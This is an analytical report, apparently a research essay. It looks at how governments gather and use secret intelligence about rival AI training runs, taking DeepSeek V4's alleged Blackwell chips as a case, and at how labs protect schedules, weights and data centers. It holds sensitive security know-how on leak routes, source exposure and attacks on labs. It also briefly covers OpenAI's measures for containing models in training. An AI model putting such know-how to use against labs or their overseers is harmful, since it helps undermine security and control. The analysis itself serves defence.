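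The official may have had separate evidence, such as an intercepted message. But some of The Information's sources may also have spoken to the government, or some of the government's to The Information, so an outsider could not rule out that both accounts began with the same people. Arab News carried a version of the Reuters story that called the news "not previously reported", but the fuller version credits The Information with the smuggling story and presents only the government's confirmation as new.

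In April, the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) repeated the official's claim. Chris McGuire, who wrote that passage, had already commented on the claim in Reuters' February story. Treating the official, Reuters and McGuire as three confirmations would count one official's statement three times.

#### Later evidence about the chips

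DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April. McGuire noted that its technical paper did not name the training chips, although the paper for its predecessor, V3, had. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) does describe testing one technique on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware. ChinaTalk thought DeepSeek was limited to Hoppers, an older generation of Nvidia chips, which contradicted the official's account.

*The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) examined a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips. Fortune (2026) reported that Bloomberg had not verified posts about the transcript. Cunningham found that DeepSeek could plausibly use that many chips to answer users and do much of V4's post-training, but that the evidence did not establish that it had pre-trained V4 on them. After studying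 job advertisements, Epoch AI (2026) guessed that Chinese labs rarely pre-train large models on domestic chips.

In November 2026, Unemployment Labs published much stronger evidence in *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Before training begins, software fills a model with random-looking numbers whose exact pattern depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Traces of this pattern survive in the finished model. Unemployment Labs recovered them from published weights and searched for the hardware that would reproduce them. Both versions of V4 matched Blackwell chips, and V3 matched Hoppers.

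The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. In a search this large, the best accidental match should be about eight standard deviations above random variation. The best matches for the six models it linked to Blackwell were 49 to 1,385 standard deviations above it. The traces show only which chips created the starting numbers. DeepSeek could have started the model on Blackwells and trained it on something else, but there is no obvious reason to do so.

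This is independent corroboration because the evidence comes from the model itself, not from the official or The Information's sources. If DeepSeek tried to remove signs of American chips, as the official expected, it missed these.

#### Later evidence about the place

Nothing comparable has appeared for Inner Mongolia. In April, CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* (2026) reported that DeepSeek was advertising jobs for a planned data center in Ulanqab, a city in the region. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* later described a site there of roughly one gigawatt that would use Huawei chips and might partly open in late 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek could not have trained V4 there because the site did not yet exist. The official may have meant another site in the region or received a garbled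 report about the planned one.

The chips might not have been in China. China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) reports that Chinese companies can rent Nvidia chips abroad and use them remotely. It also cites a White House adviser's statement that Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, had gained access to advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. A model trained abroad would carry the same traces as one trained in Inner Mongolia.

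Other evidence makes smuggling in general more plausible. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power in total have reached China. They point to a large gap between Taiwan's records of servers sent to China and China's records of servers made in Taiwan, though ordinary servers account for part of it. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) places Blackwell hardware at a project in the Yangtze River Delta, far from Inner Mongolia. Euronews' *Are Nvidia's AI chips reaching China despite US export bans, and how?* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang admitted in Senate testimony in December that smugglers were getting the company's chips into China. This evidence weakens Nvidia's earlier "far-fetched" reply but does not show where DeepSeek's chips were.

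The Decoder reported that the alleged smugglers relied on eight-chip servers, which are easier to move, but the larger version of V4 matched the GB200 or GB300, chips that companies usually install in racks of 72. This mismatch may mean that DeepSeek had more than one supplier or that the description of the smuggling route was incomplete.

#### What an outsider could conclude

| Claim | In February 2026 | In December 2026 |
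|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek trained the model on Blackwells | Plausible, but on the word of unnamed people | Very likely |
| The chips were in Inner Mongolia | Possible | Possible, with no public confirmation |
| Smugglers brought the chips into China | Possible | More plausible, but DeepSeek could have rented chips abroad |
| DeepSeek would release the model "as soon as next week" | Plausible | Too early by about seven weeks |

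On the two-part scale, an outsider in February could reasonably have given the whole statement an F3. By December, the claim about the chips deserved at least a 2, while the claim about the location was still a 3. Being right about the chips makes the government's information look somewhat better overall, but it adds little support for the claim about the location, because someone at a supplier could know what DeepSeek had bought without knowing where the chips ended up.

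Even if the official's claim was entirely right, it would have been little use to anyone who wanted to interrupt the run. The official named a region instead of a building, and DeepSeek had already trained the model.

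## Why access is lost once its information is used

The American official who spoke about DeepSeek's chips in February 2026 would not say how the government had learned of them. The evidence may have been weak, or the government may have been protecting an excellent source it hoped to hear from again.

Secret information about a training run can lose its value in two ways. The fact may go out of date, for example if the invented lab moves heron-7 from South to another site. Or the agency may lose its access, meaning the person, intercepted channel or network entry that supplied the fact. If the job moves while the agency can still read the lab's scheduler, the next report will show the change. If the lab dismisses the agency's only source while heron-7 stays at South, the agency has the correct address today but won't know next week whether it is still correct.

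Governments collect information about a rival's training runs partly to act on it, and their actions often help the rival find the leak. Access can also end when nobody has used the information, as when an engineer changes jobs or a company updates its software. The information itself goes out of date whether or not a government uses it.

### How action leads back to a source

Suppose a foreign government learns that heron-7 is running in South's second hall. The table lists four things it might do, and what the lab and the lab's government could learn from each.

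| Action | What the rival learns | How the rival might respond |
|---|---|---|
| Public accusation | Which facts the government knows, and roughly since when | Look for everyone who knew those facts |
| Sanctions on South's landlord | The government has connected the landlord with the lab | Check who handled the contract, and rent elsewhere |
| Private diplomatic warning | Much the same as from an accusation | Investigate without attention from the press |
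| Attack on the second hall | The government knew the building, and probably the hall | Close every suspected entry and resume the run elsewhere |

Once the information is used, investigators can list the people and computer systems that held it and cross out those that received it too late to have leaked it. A private warning protects a source less than it may appear to, because the officials who receive it are often best placed to start an investigation. The lab can also end the access without identifying the source. It can repair its systems and restrict the timetable to fewer staff, or move the training job so that the source has nothing to report.

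Britain lost access in this way in 1927. The prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, quoted decrypted Soviet telegrams in the House of Commons to justify breaking off relations with Moscow. The Soviet Union then switched to one-time pads, a form of encryption that is unbreakable when used correctly, and British codebreakers could not read Moscow's most important diplomatic messages for years.

The speed of an investigation depends on how many people knew the leaked fact. If five people knew which hall held heron-7, each would be a serious suspect, and at two interviews a day the investigators would finish on the third day. If 500 people knew, the interviews would take 250 days, longer than most training runs. A careless remark at a trade fair would also be a more believable explanation for the leak if 500 people could have made it.

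Repeated disclosures shorten even a long list of suspects. Suppose the lab has 2,000 staff, and a different group of 500 knows each of several facts. If the government reveals one fact, there are 500 suspects. If it reveals two, only about 125 people knew both, and if it reveals four, only about eight knew them all. This assumes that the groups overlap at random and that one person supplied everything. In practice, the same people tend to know related facts, so the list would shrink more slowly.

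Investigators may also underestimate how many people had access to a fact. In the Linwei Ding case, prosecutors and defence lawyers gave very different accounts of how widely Google had shared the documents. Loose permissions make it easier for a spy to get the fact and harder for investigators to identify the spy.

### The disclosure dilemma

*Secrets in Global Governance*, by the political scientists Carnegie and Carson, examines what happens when a government has secret evidence that another state is breaking international rules. Publishing the evidence may bring an "incrimination benefit", such as support for sanctions. It may also bring an "adaptation cost", because the target and others change their behaviour in ways that hurt the government that published it. A government faces a disclosure dilemma only when it expects both.

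During the wars in the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s, for example, Germany released drone photographs of mass graves. Serbian leaders, now aware that someone was watching, went back to destroy the graves and scatter the evidence, which damaged the case the release was meant to support.

Carnegie and Carson also describe two opposite American decisions about whether to disclose intelligence. In 1962 President Kennedy published aerial photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, which won him support at home and abroad. An internal memo the following year included the complaint that the Soviets would now "know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publicity would help other countries to act, but kept the information secret.

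A government can compromise by publishing its conclusion but not how it reached it, which intelligence officers call scrubbing. The DeepSeek statement had both problems that Carnegie and Carson see with scrubbing: other governments may need the missing details to check the claim or act on it, and they have reason to distrust a government with an interest in the outcome.

Publishing more evidence doesn't guarantee that people will believe it either. In June 2019 American officials accused Russia of secret nuclear tests without offering proof, and Russia dismissed the claim. That same week the United States released a surveillance video that appeared to show an Iranian crew removing an unexploded mine from a tanker. Carnegie and Carson report in Good Authority's *The Trump administration is revealing U.S. intelligence operations* that even allies questioned the video, partly because it was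 ambiguous. A government can therefore give its rival the chance to adapt and still get little benefit from the disclosure.

Carnegie and Carson write that disclosure poses no dilemma when the target can't adapt or is about to discover the collection method anyway. They add that companies and countries may not mind revealing old data. But age is a poor guide to what a government can safely disclose about a training run. After a run has ended, its location may be worthless to an attacker, but publishing it could still identify an engineer at the lab who would have reported on the next run.

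*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) proposes an international organisation that can receive secret evidence, check it and publish only its conclusions. For nuclear intelligence, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can play that part. Its secrecy need not be perfect. One interviewee admitted that member states expect a few governments to be able to read some of the organisation's files, but most other governments cannot. However, a state can still choose which violations to report, and no such inspectorate yet exists for AI training runs.

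### Showing a secret capability on purpose

Sometimes a government wants its rival to know what it can do, because a secret capability cannot deter anyone, but revealing the capability may stop it from working. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, introduce this problem with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a machine to deter an American attack but has not yet told the Americans about it.

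Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal* that earlier scholars overstated the case for concealment in long peacetime rivalries. States are more likely to reveal a capability if they could duplicate it by other means, and if they doubt that the rival can develop effective countermeasures. Their main case is American anti-submarine warfare in the Cold War. In the 1980s the US Navy said openly that it would hunt Soviet missile submarines in a war, but did not explain how it tracked them. The Soviet Union could not quickly rebuild its fleet in response.

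Access to an AI lab usually fails the second test. A company can replace passwords in a day and repair a known flaw in weeks, so a government that proves it has read the lab's scheduler may have to find another way in. It could say only that it knows a large training run is under way, but the lab might dismiss that as a guess. The government would lose less by revealing its access if it had a second, unrelated source for the same facts.

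The theory concerns military capabilities, so applying it to spying on companies is an extrapolation. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, debate the further risk that the technology behind a secret capability will spread. According to CSIS's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, states in a crisis might reveal such a capability as a substitute for direct military action, to reduce the risk of brinkmanship, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield.

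### A model of when to use access

If using access may destroy it, a government has to decide how important an occasion must be to justify the risk. Axelrod and Iliev (2014) present a small mathematical model of this decision in *Timing of cyber conflict*. They call the access a resource, which can depend on a software flaw, an insider or both.

The owner of the access knows the stakes this year, meaning how much it would gain by using the access now. For later years it knows only how likely each level of stakes is. The model has three other ingredients:

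- Stealth (S) is the chance that the access will still work next year if the owner uses it now.
- Persistence (P) is the chance that it will still work next year if the owner does not use it now.
- The discount factor (w) is the value today of one unit of gain a year from now. Axelrod and Iliev use 0.9.

The owner chooses a threshold, T, and uses the access only when the stakes reach it. Let p be the chance that they do so in any year, and g the average stakes when they do. The paper writes these as Pr(s ≥ T) and G(T). The expected value of the access, V, is then:

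V = p(g + wSV) + (1 − p)wPV

The first part covers a year in which the owner uses the access, gains g and has a chance S of keeping it. The second covers a year of waiting, with no gain but a chance P of keeping it. Collecting the terms in V gives:

V = p·g ÷ (1 − w[pS + (1 − p)P])

Suppose stakes from 1 to 6 are equally likely, as in the roll of a die, and use nearly always exposes the access, so S is 0.1. If P is 0.9 and the owner waits for stakes of at least 4, then p is 0.5 and g is 5:

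V = 2.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9[0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9]) = 2.5 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 4.55

The next table gives the same calculation for every threshold, and for a much less durable access.

| Use the access if the stakes are at least | Chance of this in any year | V if P = 0.9 | V if P = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (always) | 100% | 3.85 | **3.85** |
| 2 | 83% | 4.22 | 3.79 |
| 3 | 67% | 4.48 | 3.53 |
| 4 | 50% | **4.55** | 3.05 |
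| 5 | 33% | 4.26 | 2.32 |
| 6 | 17% | 3.23 | 1.32 |

When persistence is high, it is best to wait for stakes of 4 or more, because an unused access will probably still work next year. When persistence is low, it is best to use the access at once, even for stakes of 1, because the owner would probably lose it by waiting. Holding out for stakes of 6 would then give up about two-thirds of the access's value. The choice of threshold matters less when persistence is high, where a threshold of 3 is nearly as good as 4.

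Higher stealth favors using access sooner, whereas higher persistence favors waiting. In one of Axelrod and Iliev's examples, with persistence (P) at 0.8 and stealth (S) at 0.1, the best threshold is 3 and the access is worth 4.29. If S is also 0.8, the owner should use the access every year, and its value rises to 12.50. Making an accusation is roughly like the low-stealth case, and quietly reading a lab's records is roughly like the high-stealth one. An agency can read the records whenever they contain anything useful, while its government saves public action for rare occasions.

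Waiting makes more sense when some events are rare but very important. If the six possible stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 instead of 1 to 6, the best threshold in the high-persistence example rises from the fourth level to the fifth. Even when P is 0.3, the owner should ignore stakes of 1 and 2.

#### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that next year's stakes do not depend on this year's. But if a lab is halfway through a frontier training run, a government can expect the stakes to rise as the run nears completion, and may wait to use its access for that reason alone. Axelrod and Iliev acknowledge that such dependence would matter over short periods.

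A year is also a long time step for tracking training runs. If the risk of losing access is constant, an access with only a 30% chance of lasting a year has a 72% chance of lasting 100 days, so it may well outlast the training run.

More seriously, the model treats stealth and persistence as fixed, but both probably fall just as the stakes rise. A lab has most reason to watch its staff and systems closely during its most important run, so access that has lasted through two uneventful years may fail in the month the agency was saving it for.

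The owner in the model always knows whether the access still works. In reality the rival may have taken control of it, and the agency would count it as an asset even though it was harming the agency. The model also gives no separate weight to a human source's life. Axelrod and Iliev say that the expected gain should include indirect losses, but a government that leaves these out may use a source too readily.

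Stealth and persistence are hard to estimate, even afterwards. Axelrod and Iliev ask why China's army spied so widely on foreign companies when the stakes seemed moderate, and suggest that it expected either low persistence or high stealth. Either explanation fits, so the case does little to test their model. They also argue that China wasted its hold over rare-earth exports by cutting off Japan in 2010, because importers then invested in other suppliers. But when China restricted rare-earth exports again in 2025, car makers in several countries ran short of magnets, so the 2010 cutoff had weakened China's hold much less than Axelrod and Iliev expected.

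### Whether AI shortens persistence

Axelrod and Iliev predicted that more effort to find software flaws would lower persistence, the chance that unused access keeps working. Someone else who finds the same flaw may report it to the software's maker, who repairs it. People who hold such access would then use it sooner and for lower stakes. The price of each flaw would also fall.

Their paper cites a finding that researchers independently rediscovered only about 3–5% of the flaws found in the Chrome and Firefox browsers over three years. At 5%, rediscovery alone would leave persistence at about 0.98 a year. If AI raised the rate of rediscovery tenfold, persistence would fall to about 0.84, and the best threshold in the die example would drop from 4 to 3. Immediate use would become best only if the rate rose about 55-fold. The browser figures are more than a decade old. Real persistence is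 also lower even without AI, because access ends for other reasons, such as routine updates.

There is reason to expect a large rise, because AI agents can search the same code repeatedly at little cost, and attackers and defenders who use similar models will probably find many of the same flaws. The AI-made attack that Google confirmed in May 2026 does not show how long a government's stockpiled flaws now last.

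The most recent evidence, on the speed of break-ins, comes from IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (2026), which relays a New York Times report about Artex. A Chinese engineer released this AI tool in the summer for cyber defence, and hackers later adapted it for attacks. American officials believe hackers linked to China most likely used it to enter systems belonging to or used by the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department, though it is unclear how serious the breaches were. Microsoft said the tool could go from first exploring a target to lasting, privileged access "in a matter of minutes", depending on its setup and the target's defences.

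Faster break-ins could make losing access matter less. An intelligence service that can break back in within a week has less reason to save its access for a crisis, even if that access lasts only a month each time. Speed may also make intruders easier to notice. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had responded to numerous incidents involving such tools, so somebody had detected them. The 2026 evidence is therefore stronger for faster turnover of access than for a fall in spies' total access. None of this changes how long an engineer or supplier can keep passing on what they hear at work.

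### The CIA's losses in China

A human network can also fail quickly and lose several sources at once. From the last weeks of 2010 until the end of 2012, China dismantled the CIA's network of sources in the country. Published accounts differ on how many people it killed or imprisoned.

| Account | Reported losses |
|---|---|
| Taipei Times (2017), reprinting The New York Times | At least a dozen killed |
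| DW's *China 'killed CIA sources, crippled spying'* (2017), citing the same report | As many as 20 killed or imprisoned |
| Foreign Policy's *Botched CIA Communications System Helped Blow Cover of Chinese Agents* (2018) | Around 30 killed, including people close to the sources |
| Citizen Lab's *Statement on the fatal flaws found in a defunct CIA covert communications* (2022), citing Yahoo News | More than two dozen sources dead |

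The four counts are not independent. The first two rely on one New York Times investigation, and the reporter Zach Dorfman worked on both the Foreign Policy and Yahoo News stories. All four come from unnamed current and former American officials. The counts may differ partly because the higher Foreign Policy figure includes people who were not themselves CIA sources.

The cause is also in dispute. The FBI suspected Jerry Chun Shing Lee, a former CIA officer whom Chinese intelligence had paid hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to court documents. Lee pleaded guilty in 2019 to conspiring to give defence information to China and received a 19-year sentence, but the plea did not establish what had destroyed the network. Former officials told Foreign Policy that Lee alone could not account for all the losses because the CIA had kept the sources' identities from him.

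The officials put more blame on the internet-based system the CIA used to communicate with its sources. The agency gave new and unproven sources a temporary version, which was supposed to be separate from the main one. American testers later found that someone with access to the temporary version could reach the main system. This fault may have lasted only a few months, but the officials said China broke in during that time. It is unclear how China first found the system. A double agent may have handed it over, or the authorities may have seized a source's computer or noticed unusual internet traffic.

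Investigators considered careless spying as a third cause and concluded that a combination of events was to blame. Once China had identified one source, it could follow that person's meetings with CIA officers. This may explain why it also discovered some sources who were not actively using the communication system.

Iran compromised a version of the same system at around the same time. The Brush Pass' *On Agent Compromise in the Field*, also by Dorfman, describes a later Reuters investigation that found more than 350 related CIA websites, serving sources in over 20 countries. The CIA had bought their hosting in bulk, so finding one site made it easy to find the others. Some of the Iranian sources Reuters interviewed appear to have been caught in other ways.

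Nothing in these accounts suggests that the United States exposed the network by publishing or acting on what it had learned. The losses are evidence of low persistence, not low stealth. They also show the danger of counting sources without checking what they share. If ten engineers at ten data centers all report through one channel, a single fault could expose them all.

### How access can survive

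Separate sources give better protection. Suppose each of three sources has a 40% chance of surviving a public accusation. If their chances are independent, there is a 78% chance that at least one survives. If all three depend on the same communication system and would be lost or survive together, the chance is 40%. Separate sources also make it harder for the rival to work out which one supplied a particular fact.

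A plausible public explanation can also protect a source. During the Second World War, Britain read many German messages encrypted with Enigma machines. Before attacking a convoy they knew about from a decrypted message, British forces often sent an aircraft to find it, so that the convoy's crews would blame the aircraft. In the DeepSeek case, Unemployment Labs found traces of Blackwell chips in published model weights. This finding would have given the American government a public basis for its claim about the chips, but it appeared nine months after the official spoke. It also would not have explained how anyone knew about Inner Mongolia.

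This protection works only if the source is still safe. At the United Nations in October 1962, the American ambassador displayed aerial photographs of the missiles in Cuba. According to War on the Rocks, the United States kept secret its reliance on Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer. The photographs explained how the United States knew about the missiles without involving him, but Soviet authorities had arrested him three days earlier.

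The rival may also reach the wrong conclusion. German investigators repeatedly considered whether the Allies were reading Enigma, but preferred to blame spies, radar or direction-finding equipment. Germany kept using the machines throughout the war. However, in February 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor to the machines on its Atlantic submarines, and Britain could not read their messages again until December.

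The FBI began looking for the cause of the China losses around 2012 and did not arrest Lee until January 2018. Officials still disagreed then over whether to blame betrayal, hacking or both, according to a New York Times report carried by Small Wars Journal. An AI lab might be just as slow to find a leak, or might clear the real source by assuming that one person had supplied facts that came from two. But a spy can't count on this, since an anxious lab may replace its passwords and move its work before it finds the cause.

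### Losing sight of the run after an attack

An attacker needs new information immediately after an attack, but the sources that helped to choose the target may not be able to provide it. If an attack on South stops heron-7, the attacker wants to know whether the lab still has a checkpoint and whether the run has resumed elsewhere. A technician at South no longer has a run to watch, and the landlord's records will not show what Middle is doing.

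A source inside the lab's network could in principle follow the run to its new site. But the lab would probably search that network for the attacker's entry point, limit access to its plans and perhaps rename the job. If the attacker used the same entry point for spying and sabotage, the lab could end both by finding and closing it. Satellite images might show damage to South, but they would not show heron-7 restarting in a building that was already busy.

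Silence is hard to interpret when the attacker may have lost some of its access. Suppose the attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that the lab has resumed the training run, and a 40% chance that its remaining access would reveal a resumed run. If it hears nothing, the chance that the run has resumed falls only to 0.30 ÷ 0.80, or about 38%. If it were certain that its access still worked, silence would mean that the run had not resumed.

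A covert attack may preserve more access if the victim mistakes the damage for an ordinary fault. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Axelrod and Iliev write that it avoided detection for 17 months, partly because it hid changes in the centrifuges' speed from the control panel. It disabled about 1,000 of 5,000 centrifuges and probably delayed the programme by about six months.

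Outsiders could also follow the damage at Natanz without relying on the worm, because IAEA inspectors visited the plant and counted its centrifuges. AI labs have no inspectors counting their training runs, so a government that attacked a lab would have to rely mainly on its own secret access to assess the damage, just when the lab was most determined to find that access.

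## How labs and governments protect this information

AI labs aim their strictest security at model weights. Training schedules and cluster locations are harder to protect because more people know them, and anyone can remember a detail like "heron-7 is at South until July" and repeat it outside the lab. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank study, notes that weights take up terabytes, so nobody can memorise them or pass them on in conversation.

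### Why schedules leak more easily than weights

Some defences against the theft of weights barely protect a training schedule. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft set of rules for defending labs against the most capable states, proposes a physical limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If a lab set the limit at about 32 kilobytes a second, a one-terabyte model would take a year to get out. A day of scheduler records from a platform as busy as ByteDance's, with 8,500 jobs at 200 bytes each, would take less than a minute.

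The risk of a leak also grows with the number of people who know. Suppose each person who knows where heron-7 is running has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the location to a foreign service during the run.

| Who knows the location | People | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|
| 500 lab staff and 200 people at outside firms | 700 | 50% |
| 50 lab staff and 200 people at outside firms | 250 | 22% |
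| 50 lab staff and 20 people at outside firms | 70 | 7% |

The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, and real people differ greatly in how likely they are to leak. But once the lab has restricted its own staff, most of the remaining risk lies with the landlord, the cloud provider and the contractors, whom the lab controls only through contracts.

### RAND's security levels and their successors

In 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report defines five security levels (SL), each based on the attackers it should stop.

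| Level | Attackers the level should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking organisations |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Thiergart and colleagues compare a Security Level 5 (SL5) attacker to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Their group, the SL5 Task Force, began work in March 2025 and wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Nevo, who helped develop RAND's security levels, proposes a national programme with the same aim in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

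Official standards are also in development. In July 2026 the US standards institute NIST (2026) held a workshop whose agenda included an SL3 standard from RAND, the SL5 draft and a government framework for data center security. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's note, describes NIST's own draft guidance on data centers for training and running models. In August, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) set out a design for SL5 data centers for running finished models, so the design would not hide a training run.

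Most of this security work still focuses on model weights. The SL5 draft's list of critical assets covers protected models, research, software, and the models' inputs and outputs, but does not name training schedules or cluster locations. A lab could therefore follow the draft closely and still let hundreds of people know when its next training run starts.

### Compartmentalisation, job names and queue records

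The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had been limiting how many staff knew about its new projects. During work on the model o1, code-named Strawberry, employees had to check that a colleague was in the "Strawberry tent" before discussing it in shared spaces. Even so, Reuters published the code name and an outline of the project in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released the model.

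Compartmentalisation slows work because engineers take longer to diagnose a fault when they can't describe it to other teams, and separate teams may repeat the same failed experiment. Oppenheimer accepted this argument at Los Alamos and let scientists discuss their work across divisions, which is partly why Klaus Fuchs had so much to pass to the Soviet Union.

A lab could also replace the name heron-7 with a random number and change the number at each stage. An intruder who copied the queue could no longer match the job to remarks about "Heron" in the staff chat, although a job using 20,000 chips would still stand out. The lab would need a private list linking numbers to projects, and that list would be worth stealing. Engineers would also sometimes stop the wrong job.

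Schedulers can hide jobs as well as rename them. Slurm has a setting that prevents users from seeing one another's jobs, which would hide heron-7 from most employees. The engineers who run the cluster still need to see every job, and researchers would find it harder to plan around one another's work. A researcher who notices that 20,000 chips have been unavailable since 4 May can also still guess a lot about the hidden job.

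### Vetting and contractor rules

Vetting is meant to identify people a foreign service could bribe, pressure or persuade. Thiergart and colleagues propose assigning every position one of five sensitivity levels and having all staff complete a disclosure form modelled on the one for American security clearances. The lab would rescreen staff every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Staff at the third level and above would have to report foreign contacts, those at the fourth and above would also have to give notice of travel, and those at the highest would accept restrictions on what they do after leaving.

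Thiergart and colleagues concede that a company cannot vet people as well as a government can, and may need the government's help. A check at hiring also misses people who change later, as Linwei Ding appears to have done after about three years at Google. The level of vetting depends on access to protected models and critical systems, so an events planner who knows the launch date might get only the lightest check.

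Under the draft, suppliers would have to pass a lab's security conditions on to their own subcontractors. Outside technicians would need an escort at all times in protected areas, where two fully cleared people would always have to be present. If a site had four faults a day and each required a two-hour visit with two cleared employees present, escorting would take 16 hours of their time a day.

Escorts cannot supervise contractors with remote access, who never enter the building. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the newsletter attacksurfaceai, refers to reports that unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 through access meant for a contractor. The reported breach exposed a finished model, but a training schedule could leak in much the same way if a contractor had access to a lab's calendars.

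### Isolated networks and confidential hardware

OpenAI no longer lets its frontier models use the live internet during training. Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reported the change in October as a response to a series of incidents. OpenAI described its safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. According to a Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and OpenAI can halt the output of a model under research within 35 seconds of an order.

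OpenAI introduced these measures to contain its models, not to hide its training schedule. They may block some routes into the training machines, but engineers could still discuss the run by email or read about it on a connected laptop.

The SL5 draft goes further and would cut the whole development network off from outside networks. A foreign service could then read the scheduler only through an insider, a physical break-in or equipment tampered with beforehand. Invoices, travel bookings and letters to the landlord would probably remain on ordinary systems.

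The draft would also require each group of machines that holds protected weights to be inside one building, and large transfers between buildings to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make training across several sites infeasible. In the invented lab, Middle and South could no longer pre-train a model together. The rule would make weights harder to steal but could make the run easier to find, because all of it would take place in one building.

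Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory, can hide a customer's work from the cloud provider. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host machine's processor for part of this protection, and that commercial products are not designed to resist physical attacks. Adding stronger protection to a chip takes years, so labs have to ask for it early. Even perfect confidential computing would not hide from South's landlord that the lab has kept 2,500 machines busy since 4 May.

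### Deception

A lab could make a leak less useful by running decoys alongside the real training run. At $2 per chip-hour, a decoy as large as heron-7 would cost $57.6 million over 60 days and take 20,000 chips away from useful work. It might also alarm a rival that believed it was real.

Giving each department a slightly different launch date costs much less than a decoy run. If one of the false dates appears in a foreign official's speech, the lab knows which department to investigate. But wrong dates disrupt the work of people who rely on them, staff may resent the trick, and a publicly traded company must not mislead its shareholders. There is no public evidence that any AI lab uses decoy runs.

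Governments can also use double agents to pass on false information. In the United States, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) keeps agencies that run such operations from working at cross-purposes, according to former officials quoted by Defense One (2025).

### What the labs have committed to

In May 2025 Anthropic announced stronger protections for its most capable models, including more than 100 security controls. Among these were a limit on outgoing data and a requirement that two people authorise access to weights. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended protection roughly equal to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, together with an older framework, describes how the company manages severe risks from its models. All three companies wrote these commitments mainly to prevent theft or misuse of models,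 so any protection for training schedules is mostly a by-product.

A commentator at the newsletter attacksurfaceai estimates that the frontier labs are at roughly SL3, which would not stop a determined state. RAND was still presenting its SL3 standard in July 2026, so labs hardly had a settled test to pass. Security officers from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, but their involvement does not commit either company to following it.

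### The Gladstone study

The most detailed public criticism of the labs' security comes from Gladstone AI, an American company that works on AI and national security. Its report *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) draws on a year of work and interviews with more than 100 people, including lab researchers, former intelligence officers and data center executives.

As independent researchers with the right friends, they were receiving updates on labs' confidential training runs as early as 2020, and they found that leaks were still extremely common in 2025. They also described hiring through social networks with little regard for national security. One former OpenAI researcher told them that the company had left two security flaws unfixed for months after staff reported them. Together, the researcher said, the flaws could have let someone find and remove the company's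 most valuable weights.

Harris and Harris also toured a data center with former special forces operators in November 2024. They found security uneven, partly because data center companies followed their customers' contracts rather than a common standard. The special forces veterans thought an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could close a $2 billion site for at least six months, though simple additions could block the cheapest versions.

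The study's boldest claim is that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab. That claim rests largely on the judgement of anonymous former officials, and readers cannot check how they reached it. Redactions hide other evidence, and the interviewees were not a representative sample. The interviews are better evidence of weak security than of how often spies have exploited it. Harris and Harris report that security at most labs had improved somewhat since the pair's earlier work in 2024.

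They recommend building new research facilities far from cities, where eavesdroppers would find it harder to hide. This would protect conversations, but a large, heavily guarded site in open country is easier to notice from above than an office in San Francisco.

### Counterintelligence in the United States

In 2025 Harris and Harris found that American labs received no regular briefings on foreign threats. The NSA has since said it is working with labs, and some labs have hired former intelligence officers. But according to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), no single federal agency is in charge of analysing new risks to data centers, coordinating with the industry and leading the response to an attack.

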